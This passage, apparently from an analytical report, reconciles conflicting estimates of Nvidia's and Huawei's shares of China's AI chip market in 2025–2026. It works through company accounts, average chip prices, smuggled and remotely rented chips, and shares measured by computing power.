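| DIGITIMES, April 2026 | 2026 (forecast) | Units | High-end cloud accelerators, probably Chinese suppliers' only | Huawei over 50% |
| Goldman Sachs, in DIGITIMES, July 2026 | 2026 (forecast) | Units | AI chips | All Chinese suppliers over 50% |
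| Morgan Stanley, April 2026 | 2030 (forecast) | Revenue | AI chips | Self-sufficiency 86% in a $67 billion market |
| Morgan Stanley, in Wallstreetcn, July 2026 | 2030 (forecast) | Revenue | AI GPUs | Self-sufficiency about 70% in a $91 billion market |
| Bloomberg survey, in TrendForce | Next 12 months (expectation) | Budgets | Surveyed companies | Domestic chips 46%, up from 30% |
| Unnamed source, in 中金在线, November 2026 | 2026 (forecast) | Not stated | General-purpose GPUs | Domestic share 9.6% |

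Differences in which chips are counted explain the lowest domestic share in the table, and probably much of the gap between TrendForce's 50% and its later figures. They can also have a large effect within a single category. DIGITIMES's growth rate implies that Chinese suppliers shipped 0.90 million high-end accelerators in 2025, while IDC counted 1.65 million Chinese cards of all kinds. If both are right, almost half of the Chinese cards were not high-end.

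Bernstein's and IDC's figures probably differ because Bernstein expected fewer Nvidia chips to reach China in 2026 than IDC later counted. The difference between revenue and units is a less convincing explanation. For Chinese suppliers to have 79% of the revenue with 64% of the units, their chips would have to cost about twice as much as foreign ones on average, which could be true only if Nvidia was selling mostly small, cheap cards.

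TrendForce and IDC differ even more, although both are describing 2025, which is already over. TrendForce puts foreign suppliers at 34% of the AI server market, while IDC gives Nvidia and AMD 59% of the cards. Leaving out small cards would explain the gap only if TrendForce excluded about 1.5 million of Nvidia's 2.2 million cards and none of the Chinese suppliers', which is implausible because Chinese companies sell small cards too. TrendForce may be counting whole servers or giving more weight to expensive chips. If not, the two firms disagree about how many Nvidia chips entered China.

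Analysts also disagree about Chinese output. DIGITIMES expected Chinese high-end shipments to grow by 136% in 2026, while TrendForce expected 83%. Starting from DIGITIMES's base of 0.90 million chips, TrendForce's rate would give 1.65 million instead of 2.12 million. Estimates of Huawei's past sales vary too. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* (2026), which is based on the firm's own model of the chip industry, puts Huawei's accelerator revenue at $4.73 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025. That would be 63% of the $7.5 billion Huawei reportedly earned in the whole year. Futurum's figure is easier to reconcile with the roughly $11 billion that Bernstein's estimates imply.

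The largest uncertainty for the rest of 2026 is how many H200s Beijing will let into China. If Chinese suppliers ship the 2.12 million high-end chips that DIGITIMES estimates, foreign suppliers can ship only about 236,000 for the Chinese share to reach the 90% that TrendForce forecast in August. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November. If Beijing let in even half of them before the end of the year, the Chinese share would fall below that forecast.

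## The figures tested against company sales and average prices

The two companies' sales provide a check on outside estimates of their market shares. Nvidia publishes accounts every quarter. Huawei's figures come from a Financial Times report about its internal expectations.

### What Nvidia's "zero" covers

Huang said in 2026 that Nvidia's share of new AI accelerators for data centres in China had "now dropped to zero". He was speaking on a podcast by the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group. Tom's Hardware reported the remark and also quoted Nvidia's annual report, in which the company calls itself "effectively foreclosed" from that market. At the time, Nvidia had not shipped any H200s under its new licences, so zero was roughly right for current sales.

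It was soon out of date. In the quarter that ended on 26 July, Nvidia shipped some H200s to customers based in China, Kress said on Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). They made up less than 1% of its $89.0 billion in data-centre revenue, or less than $890 million. In the next quarter, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China. That was only about 2% of its reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion, but it equals a tenth of the whole Chinese market in Bernstein's forecast for 2026.

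Nvidia's sales forecasts could also give the impression that it sold nothing in China. Nvidia left data-centre compute revenue from China out of its outlooks for February to April and May to July 2026. "Compute" here means processors and the systems built around them, not networking equipment. Kress repeated the exclusion in August, citing geopolitical uncertainty.

Leaving sales out of an outlook is a precaution, though, and the company may still expect some. In August Nvidia forecast third-quarter revenue of about $108 billion, with nothing from data-centre compute sales in China. Actual revenue was $115.8 billion, and the $2.4 billion from China made up almost a third of the difference. The outlook for the quarter ending in January 2027 also excludes these sales, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026). Zero is a better guess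 this time because Nvidia has stopped the licensed shipments.

The licensed sales were also less attractive to Nvidia than its other business. Nvidia said in its filing for the July quarter that it had been unable to pass any of the 25% US tariff on to customers and had taken a $0.4 billion charge for surplus H200 stock and purchase commitments. It also had licences for more chips than it could sell.

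### China in Nvidia's accounts

Nvidia reported $12.4 billion in revenue from China, including Hong Kong, in its filing for the six months to 26 July 2026. The table combines that filing with the annual figures that edgar.tools' *Segment Information* reproduces from Nvidia's accounts.

| Period (approximate months) | Revenue from customers based in China, $ billion | Share of Nvidia's total revenue |
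|---|---|---|
| February–April 2025 | 9.7 | 22% |
| May–July 2025 | 4.0 | 9% |
| August 2025–January 2026 (six months) | 6.0 | 5% |
| February–April 2026 | 4.6 | 6% |
| May–July 2026 | 7.9 | 8% |

This line doubled between the summer of 2025 and the summer of 2026, but that doesn't mean Nvidia's sales of AI chips in China doubled. Nvidia assigns revenue to the country where its direct customer has its headquarters, and warns that the end customer and the delivery address may be elsewhere. Direct customers include distributors, makers of graphics cards and companies that assemble servers. Chips that a Chinese server maker buys for a data centre in Europe therefore count as Chinese revenue, while chips that a Taiwanese manufacturer puts in servers for a buyer in Shanghai count as Taiwanese.

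Nvidia adopted this method in the third quarter of its fiscal 2026, which ended in October 2025. It calculated the China figures in its earlier reports differently, so they can't be compared directly with the ones in the table.

The China line also covers every kind of product. Nvidia divides its revenue into Data Center and Edge Computing, which includes consumer PCs and workstations, but doesn't publish the split for China. Edge Computing brought in $7.2 billion worldwide in the July quarter, while customers based in China spent $7.9 billion across both categories. Even if those customers had bought every Edge Computing product Nvidia sold, they would have spent at least $0.7 billion on data-centre products.

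The true amount must be much larger, since customers in other countries also buy gaming and workstation products. The licensed H200s accounted for less than $0.9 billion of it. The rest was probably networking equipment and chips for data centres outside China. This is consistent with Huang's "zero", which referred to accelerators for use inside China.

The licensed sales are more useful for testing Bernstein's forecast. By 25 October they totalled $2.4 billion to $3.3 billion, depending on how far below 1% the July quarter was. Bernstein had forecast $2.0 billion for the year. If the other sellers matched their forecasts, Nvidia's share of revenue would be 10% to 13% and Huawei's 47% to 49%. Bernstein's dollar forecast for Nvidia was therefore fairly close, though more by luck than foresight if it had not expected Washington to license the H200.

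### Huawei's $12 billion

According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei based the $12 billion in revenue it expected for 2026 on orders it had received from large Chinese technology companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. It planned to make about 750,000 Ascend 950PRs during the year. Mujtaba wrote that the 950PR accounted for most of the expected revenue.

Huawei records revenue from an order only when it delivers the chips, and the timetable was tight. Analysts at JP Morgan estimated that an Ascend takes about eight months to manufacture and package, compared with about three months for a similar chip at TSMC. The 950PR entered mass production in March. If that means the factory began processing silicon in volume then, the first large batches would have been ready only in November. This would explain why Xu said in September that not many 950PRs had reached the market.

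A delay could therefore leave Huawei with a considerably smaller share than expected. Suppose the 950PR was to bring in two-thirds of the $12 billion, or $8 billion, and half of the chips were delayed until 2027. Huawei's revenue for 2026 would drop to $8 billion. If all other sellers matched Bernstein's forecast, Huawei's share would be 40%.

Dividing revenue by the number of chips gives an average price, which shows whether the revenue and unit figures are compatible. IDC counted 812,000 Huawei cards in 2025. For 2026, a low estimate of Huawei's units is 1.06 million, the minimum implied by DIGITIMES's forecast for high-end chips, and a high estimate is 1.5 million, Epoch AI's estimate of production. A middle estimate of 1.35 million adds the 572,000 cards IDC counted in the first half to the 780,000 its forecast would imply for the second.

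| Revenue figure | Revenue, $ billion | Units | Average per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, Financial Times | 7.5 | 812,000 | $9,200 |
| 2025, implied by Bernstein | about 11 | 812,000 | $13,500 |
| 2026, low units | 12 | 1.06 million | $11,300 |
| 2026, middle units | 12 | 1.35 million | $8,900 |
| 2026, high units | 12 | 1.5 million | $8,000 |

Huawei's own revenue figures fit well with IDC's unit figures. If the middle estimate is right, the average price stays at around $9,000 in both years, which is plausible for a company that was replacing one generation of chips with another. A somewhat higher average would also be plausible, because strong demand had reportedly pushed up the price of the 950PR by about 20%.

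Bernstein's figure for 2025 fits less well, because Huawei's average price would have had to fall from $13,500 to $11,300 or less while customers were competing for its chips. A shift to cheaper models could explain such a fall, but a simpler explanation is that Bernstein's figure included complete systems or was too high.

### The price needed to reconcile Bernstein and IDC

Nvidia's figures are harder to reconcile. If the $2.0 billion that Bernstein forecast for the whole year had come from the 678,000 accelerators that IDC counted by the end of June, the average price would be about $2,950. Even that price assumes that Nvidia shipped nothing in the second half. Adding the 940,000 units that IDC's forecast would suggest for July to December lowers the average to about $1,200.

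A rough price for the H200 shows how low these averages are. Several of the ten approved Chinese buyers had each received around 10,000 H200s by early November. If all ten had, and Nvidia's $2.4 billion to $3.3 billion of licensed sales were for those chips, each chip would have cost between $24,000 and $33,000. The price would be higher if fewer were delivered. The revenue can't include most of the 600,000 H200s reportedly held in Hong Kong, because counting all of them would put the price at $5,500 or less.

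The average for 2025 is a better comparison, because it covers the mix of large and small cards that Nvidia sold in China. Bernstein's revised estimate implies revenue of about $11 billion that year, or $5,000 for each of the 2.2 million cards IDC counted. According to Nvidia's accounts, customers based in China spent $19.7 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, which would be about $8,900 per card if they had spent it all on those cards. That is only a rough upper limit, because some cards may have reached China through Taiwanese companies.

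An average of $2,950 would therefore require a large shift towards small cards. If a large accelerator costs $12,000 and a small one $2,000, more than 90% of the cards would have to be small to reach that average. No mix could average $1,200, because even the small card costs more. Prices can reconcile the Bernstein and IDC figures only if nearly all of Nvidia's units were small cards and almost no more units followed after June.

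### Estimated revenue shares for the first half of 2026

One can also convert IDC's unit counts into revenue shares by assuming a price for each group of sellers. The counts are 678,000 for Nvidia, 572,000 for Huawei and 758,000 for all other sellers.

For Nvidia, the low price is $3,000, roughly the price at which Bernstein's forecast would hold. The middle price is the 2025 average of $5,000, and the high price is $9,000, just above the limit from Nvidia's accounts. Huawei's price is $9,000 in three of the four cases. The first case uses $11,300, the highest of the 2026 averages, to give Huawei the best chance of reaching 50%.

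The price used for the other sellers is $6,000 throughout, which lies between two estimates of their average price. Bernstein forecast $10.1 billion of revenue for them in 2026. Doubling their first-half units gives 1.5 million cards for the year, or an average of $6,700 each. Excluding AMD, whose forecast revenue of $3.0 billion looks high, lowers the average to about $5,000.

| Case | Nvidia's price | Huawei's price | Nvidia's share of revenue | Huawei's share of revenue |
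|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most favourable to Huawei | $3,000 | $11,300 | 16% | 50% |
| Low Nvidia price | $3,000 | $9,000 | 17% | 44% |
| Middle Nvidia price | $5,000 | $9,000 | 26% | 39% |
| High Nvidia price | $9,000 | $9,000 | 39% | 33% |

In the middle case, changing the other sellers' average price to $5,000 or $6,700 moves Nvidia's share by less than two percentage points and Huawei's by less than three. The result depends much more on the average price of Nvidia's cards. Huawei leads by revenue if that price is below about $7,600. It was probably well below that in 2025, and it is unlikely to have risen in the first half of 2026, when Nvidia could sell hardly any of its large chips in China. So Huawei probably had the larger revenue in that half-year, even though IDC counted more Nvidia units.

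Huawei's 50% is possible under favourable assumptions, but Nvidia's 8% is not. For 678,000 units to make up 8% of revenue, Nvidia's cards would have to cost about $1,200 to $1,400 on average, less than half of even the low price in the table.

### Where Nvidia's other units came from

H200s make up very little of IDC's count. At $24,000 each, the licensed shipments in the July quarter come to 37,000 chips at most, and some of those will have arrived after IDC's period ended in June. Nvidia reported no data-centre compute revenue from China in 2026 for the remaining units, which number about 640,000.

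Bernstein underestimated Nvidia's licensed sales by $0.4 billion to $1.3 billion, and most of those sales came after June. An error of that size would change Nvidia's share of the year's revenue by only a few percentage points, so it can't explain the figures.

Old stock of H20s from before the April 2025 ban is a more natural explanation, and there are signs of stockpiling. Customers based in China spent $9.7 billion with Nvidia from February to April 2025, more than in any quarter since. After that, Nvidia supplied almost no new H20s. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia had no H20 revenue from China in the quarter to July 2025, and VectorShift, a site that summarises earnings calls, puts H20 sales in the following quarter at about $50 million.

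But the quantities are too large to be old stock alone. IDC's reports imply that Nvidia shipped about 1.67 million units in the year to June 2026. If nearly all of these were H20s bought before the ban, companies in China would have been holding 38% more cards than Nvidia shipped there in the first half of 2025. They would also have left many of the cards unused for a year while short of chips. Old stock probably accounts for part of the count, and for more of it in late 2025 than in 2026.

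The best explanation for most of the remainder is that IDC counts products that Bernstein and Nvidia leave out. Nvidia reports workstation products under Edge Computing, so its statements about data-centre compute don't cover them. Some workstation cards can run AI models in a server, and IDC might count the ones used that way. Nvidia reported strong sales of workstations with its latest Blackwell chips in the July quarter, although it didn't say where they were sold.

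Nvidia's reported revenue from customers based in China is large enough to include 640,000 of these cards. At $3,000 each, they would cost $1.9 billion, or 15% of what those customers spent with Nvidia in the six months to July. But large sales of the B30, the cheaper chip that Bernstein once expected to sell well, would be hard to reconcile with Nvidia's claim to be shut out of China's data-centre compute market, because the B30 would count as data-centre compute.

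Nvidia's reported revenue from China may leave out some chips sold through resellers, although resale doesn't increase the total number of chips. Customers based in Taiwan spent $27.0 billion with Nvidia in the July quarter. If 3% of that was for cards that ended up in China, the reported China revenue would be $0.8 billion too low. This matters to an analyst who estimates Nvidia's Chinese sales from its accounts, but it doesn't explain which products IDC counted. Nvidia would still need a licence for any advanced chip that reached China legally through a reseller. Some chips may also have been smuggled in.

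Confusion between chips and cards is the weakest explanation. If IDC had counted each Nvidia card twice, the true number of cards would be 339,000 and Nvidia's share would fall to 20%, still far above 8%. If IDC had made a similar mistake with Huawei's two-die 910C, it would have overstated Huawei's shipments, and correcting the mistake would widen Nvidia's lead.

Counting small cards would also change the full-year revenue shares. If Nvidia sells another 640,000 of them in the second half of 2026, again at $3,000, its Chinese sales for the year, including the licensed Hopper chips, would be $6.2 billion to $7.1 billion. If the other sellers matched Bernstein's forecast, Nvidia would have 22% to 24% of revenue and Huawei 41% to 43%. These figures slightly overstate Nvidia's share, because a consistent count would also add any small Chinese cards that Bernstein left out.

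## Chips outside the recorded market and shares by computing power

Chinese companies also use Nvidia chips that they did not buy from Nvidia or its dealers. Smugglers and resellers bring some into the country, and foreign cloud companies rent out others from data centres abroad. This is probably part of why Xu found Nvidia's share so hard to work out. Many chips that Nvidia sold legally in earlier years are also still running, although they don't appear in counts of new sales.

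### Smuggled and resold chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most detailed public estimate of smuggling, estimates that a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. One H100-equivalent is the rated computing power of one Nvidia H100. The median corresponds to about 466,000 chips, of which about 280,000 arrived in 2025.

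Epoch estimated the total in two ways and combined the results. The first method added up known cases of chips leaving the legal supply chain, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up most of this count. US prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro sent $2.5 billion of servers to a front company, which passed most of them on to China. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch lowered this count to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then raised it to allow for undetected cases, which gave about 530,000.

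The second way was to multiply the number of vendors in China's grey market by the number of chips each one sells, using press investigations for both. This gave about 700,000 chips.

The detection rate is the weakest input. Epoch assumed that investigators had found about a quarter of the trade, partly because detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud are similar, but it allowed for a range of 10% to 80%. Other estimates are close to Epoch's but not independent of it. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated 140,000 chips for 2024, and Epoch modelled its vendor calculation on that work. The newsletter ChinaTalk extended the center's figure to reach 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025.

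Trade statistics are a better check on chips outside the recorded market. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The hardware in the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases was worth about $32,000 per chip at manufacturers' prices. At that value, the $3.2 billion gap would equal roughly 100,000 chips shipped through Malaysia alone.

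Including smuggled chips hardly changes either company's share of units sold. IDC probably missed most of these chips, since a server sold to a company in Singapore would look like a sale in Singapore. Adding Epoch's figure of 280,000 smuggled chips to IDC's count for 2025 would raise Nvidia's share from 55% to 58%.

The effect on revenue shares is much larger, because smugglers deal mostly in the best chips. At $32,000 each, 280,000 chips are worth $9 billion. Adding that to Bernstein's revised figures would raise Nvidia's share of 2025 revenue from about 40% to 55%.

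Epoch's estimate stops at the end of 2025, and the recent disruption of several large smuggling operations may have reduced the flow of smuggled chips. But even a reduced flow would matter in the small market that Bernstein forecast for 2026. With 110,000 smuggled chips, the low end of Epoch's range for 2025, Nvidia's share would rise from 8% to 20%. With 280,000, it would reach 33%, just behind Huawei's 36%.

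### Chips rented abroad

A Chinese company can also rent Nvidia chips in a foreign data centre and use them over the internet, which US rules generally allowed until November 2026. Some of the largest Chinese companies rely on this. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the rented computing power at about 1.03 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. The central estimate is higher than the 880,000 that Epoch expects Huawei to produce in 2026. The largest known or reported project is a ByteDance cluster run by Oracle in Johor, Malaysia. ChinaTalk's analyst, Aqib Zakaria, assigned a range to each such project and then multiplied the total to allow for undiscovered ones. Zakaria considered this the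 most uncertain part of the estimate.

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, an analysis from May 2026, gives a much wider range of 670,000 to 9 million. The upper figure is a ceiling based on the computing power left after American AI companies have rented theirs. According to the analysis, the true amount is probably near the bottom of the range if press reports are accurate.

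Individual deals are small by comparison. According to a Financial Times report summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026), the British company Nscale has about $3 billion of leasing deals with Chinese customers, including one under which Tencent is to use 6,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in Indonesia. ChinaTalk rates the similar B200 at about 2.5 H100s. If the same rating applies to the GB300, Tencent would get 15,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.5% of ChinaTalk's total.

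The line between smuggling and renting isn't always clear. Epoch's smuggling estimate includes Megaspeed's missing chips, and American officials also suspect Megaspeed of selling Chinese companies remote access to US chips (McQue, 2026, *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*). A company can also rent banned chips inside China. Bloomberg obtained documents in which the Chinese AI company Moonshot agreed to rent 32 servers with B300s there (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). Moonshot disputes the documents.

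Some Chinese companies may also own chips abroad. Quartz (2026) reported that their subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia may have bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips without the required licences before the US Commerce Department clarified its rules in May 2026. No public count of these chips exists.

### The US rule of November 2026

On 19 November 2026 the United States began requiring a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, the US government's measure of how much arithmetic a chip can do. About 760 H100s would reach that threshold, and Tencent's 6,000 chips in Indonesia would total about twenty times as much.

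The rule shows that officials believe such arrangements exist on a scale worth regulating. It gives data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold 90 days to get a licence, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The customers' behaviour is further evidence of these arrangements. A week before the rule took effect, Chinese AI companies were trying to rent more Nvidia capacity abroad because they feared new restrictions, according to three people cited in a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026).

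But the rule gives little indication of the total computing power involved. The agency did not quantify it, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) noted, and a single modest cluster can cross the rule's threshold. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products or videos, so some renting can continue without a licence.

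### Which counts include these chips

The shares in the October news probably all exclude smuggled and rented chips. Other counts include some of these chips, as the table shows. The table's entries for Bernstein and IDC are inferences.

| Count | Smuggled into China | Rented abroad | Bought in earlier years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein's revenue shares | Probably not | Probably not | No |
| IDC's shipments in China | Probably few | Probably not | Only if servers shipped late |
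| Nvidia's revenue from customers based in China | Only if the first buyer was based there | Only if the data centre's supplier was based there | No |
| Epoch AI's data on who owns AI chips | Yes, since 30 April 2026 | Under the owner, not the renter | Yes |
| ChinaTalk's estimate of China's computing power | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Shares of the year's computing power

Nvidia led Huawei by units in 2025, but its main legal chip for China, the H20, was much slower at arithmetic than Huawei's 910C. By ChinaTalk's figures, an H20 is worth about 0.15 H100s and a 910C about 0.77. The table counts every Nvidia card in IDC's 2025 figures as an H20 and every Huawei card as a 910C, then adds Epoch's median estimate of 480,000 H100-equivalents smuggled that year. It treats the two companies as the whole market.

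| 2025 | Nvidia | Huawei | Nvidia's share | Huawei's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards counted by IDC | 2.2 million | 812,000 | 73% | 27% |
| Computing power of those cards, in H100-equivalents | 330,000 | 625,000 | 35% | 65% |
| The same with smuggled chips | 810,000 | 625,000 | 56% | 44% |

Huawei led in computing power among the recorded cards, but counting smuggled chips would put Nvidia back in the lead. That second result is uncertain because Nvidia would need about 295,000 smuggled H100-equivalents to match Huawei, and the low end of Epoch's range for 2025 is 189,000.

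The calculation overstates Huawei's computing power because it treats all the company's cards as 910Cs. Huawei also sells the older 910B, which is equivalent to about 0.34 H100s. Huawei would still lead Nvidia's recorded cards in computing power if only a sixth of its own cards were 910Cs and the rest were 910Bs. Nvidia's figure could be too high or too low, because many of its cards in IDC's count were probably smaller models with different ratings.

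Comparing chips by arithmetic speed also undervalues the H20. Nvidia left it with fast memory, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 at running trained models. The 910C's memory is about as fast as an H100's. If an H20 and a 910C were equally useful for running models, the shares would return to 73% and 27%.

For the first half of 2026, the same method gives Huawei an even larger lead. Epoch's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output implies an average of 0.59 H100s per chip, so the 572,000 Huawei cards IDC counted would equal about 336,000 H100s. Nvidia's 678,000 cards would equal only 102,000 if they were all H20s. Huawei would then have 77% of the two companies' combined computing power, with 46% of their cards.

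A small number of H200s could change this quickly, since each has about as much computing power as an H100. The $2.4 billion of Hopper products that Nvidia sold to China in its third quarter would be about 100,000 H200s at $24,000 each, with as much computing power as all 678,000 of those first-half cards. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong have about two-thirds of the computing power of Huawei's 2026 output.

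### The installed base

ChinaTalk's figures also allow a comparison of all the chips sold in China since 2020, including Nvidia's A100, A800, H800 and H20. The table uses ChinaTalk's median estimates for smuggled and rented chips, all of which ChinaTalk assumes are Nvidia's.

| Seller | Chips sold legally | Share of those chips | Share of their computing power | Share with smuggled chips | Share with smuggled and rented chips |
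|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.93 million | 44% | 32% | 49% | 67% |
| Huawei | 1.25 million | 28% | 51% | 39% | 25% |
| Other Chinese suppliers | 1.20 million | 27% | 15% | 11% | 7% |
| AMD | 0.04 million | 1% | 2% | 1% | 1% |

Huawei's 51% is its share of the computing power that all sellers legally supplied over about five years, so it is close to the figure in the October news only by coincidence.

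Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* similarly reports that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia in the past year as the leading source of AI computing power in China. It was written before Epoch added smuggled chips to the data in April 2026, and those chips probably put Nvidia back ahead. Using ChinaTalk's figures for everything else, Nvidia leads inside China if smugglers brought in more than about 260,000 H100-equivalents, and even the low end of Epoch's range for smuggled chips is above that.

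The total for all sources, including rented chips, is about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (range 1.8 million to 4.8 million). ChinaTalk's Nick Corvino reached nearly the same total by estimating how much computing power China's AI companies need. The two analysts worked separately, but Corvino admitted to a good deal of guesswork, so the close match may be luck. Neither the total nor the table subtracts chips that have burned out. Subtracting them would mostly lower the shares of companies whose chips are older.

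IDC counted more Nvidia cards in 2025 alone than ChinaTalk found in legal sales since 2020, which supports the explanation that IDC includes many smaller cards. Prices also support it. Epoch puts China's H20 purchases at almost $18 billion, or about $12,000 per chip on ChinaTalk's count. At that price, the $11 billion that Bernstein's estimates imply for Nvidia in 2025 would have bought at most 920,000 H20s, well under half of IDC's 2.2 million cards.

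### Huawei's output and Nvidia's worldwide output

Huawei looks much smaller when it is compared with Nvidia by computing power. Epoch AI's median estimates for 2026, which rate the Ascend 950 at about half an H100, put Huawei's computing power at less than 4% of Nvidia's. Even at the ends of Epoch's ranges that most favor Huawei, the figure is only 6%.

McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025, reached a similar result. It estimated that if Huawei made a million chips in 2026, it would produce less than 3% as much computing power as Nvidia. If it made two million, the figure would be 4%, falling to 2% in 2027 as Nvidia's chips improved.

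Huawei can still lead in China despite these worldwide comparisons, because Nvidia sells nearly all its chips elsewhere. But Nvidia could easily regain its position there if both governments let it, since sending China slightly less than 4% of its 2026 output would match Huawei's entire output for the year.

Estimates of Huawei's production differ more than these percentages suggest. McGuire cited a US government figure of 200,000 Chinese AI chips for 2025 and other estimates of up to 400,000 for Huawei. McGuire doubled the highest public estimate to get the high case of 800,000. Epoch later put Huawei's 2025 output at 800,000, and IDC counted 812,000 cards shipped, so the high case was closest to the later figures. If Huawei had delivered only 200,000, its share of the recorded cards' computing power that year would have been about 32% instead of 65%.

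According to Epoch, the main limit on Huawei's production is the supply of high-bandwidth memory. Of the 1.5 million Huawei chips Epoch expects in 2026, 750,000 are 950PRs, which probably use slower memory to avoid the shortage. Another 430,000 are 910Cs with Korean memory that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled in. Only 240,000 chips, all 950DTs, would use Chinese high-bandwidth memory, and the other 80,000 would use smuggled memory.

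Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. The 910Cs that depend on it and on memory smuggled in 2025 account for nearly 40% of Huawei's computing power that year, so Huawei will have to replace them to keep its output from falling. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, it could make chips with the computing power of about a million H100s in 2028, little more than its total from all sources in 2026. It could add to that with smuggled memory or with more chips like the 950PR. Bernstein's forecast for Chinese suppliers as a group in 2028 was much more optimistic.
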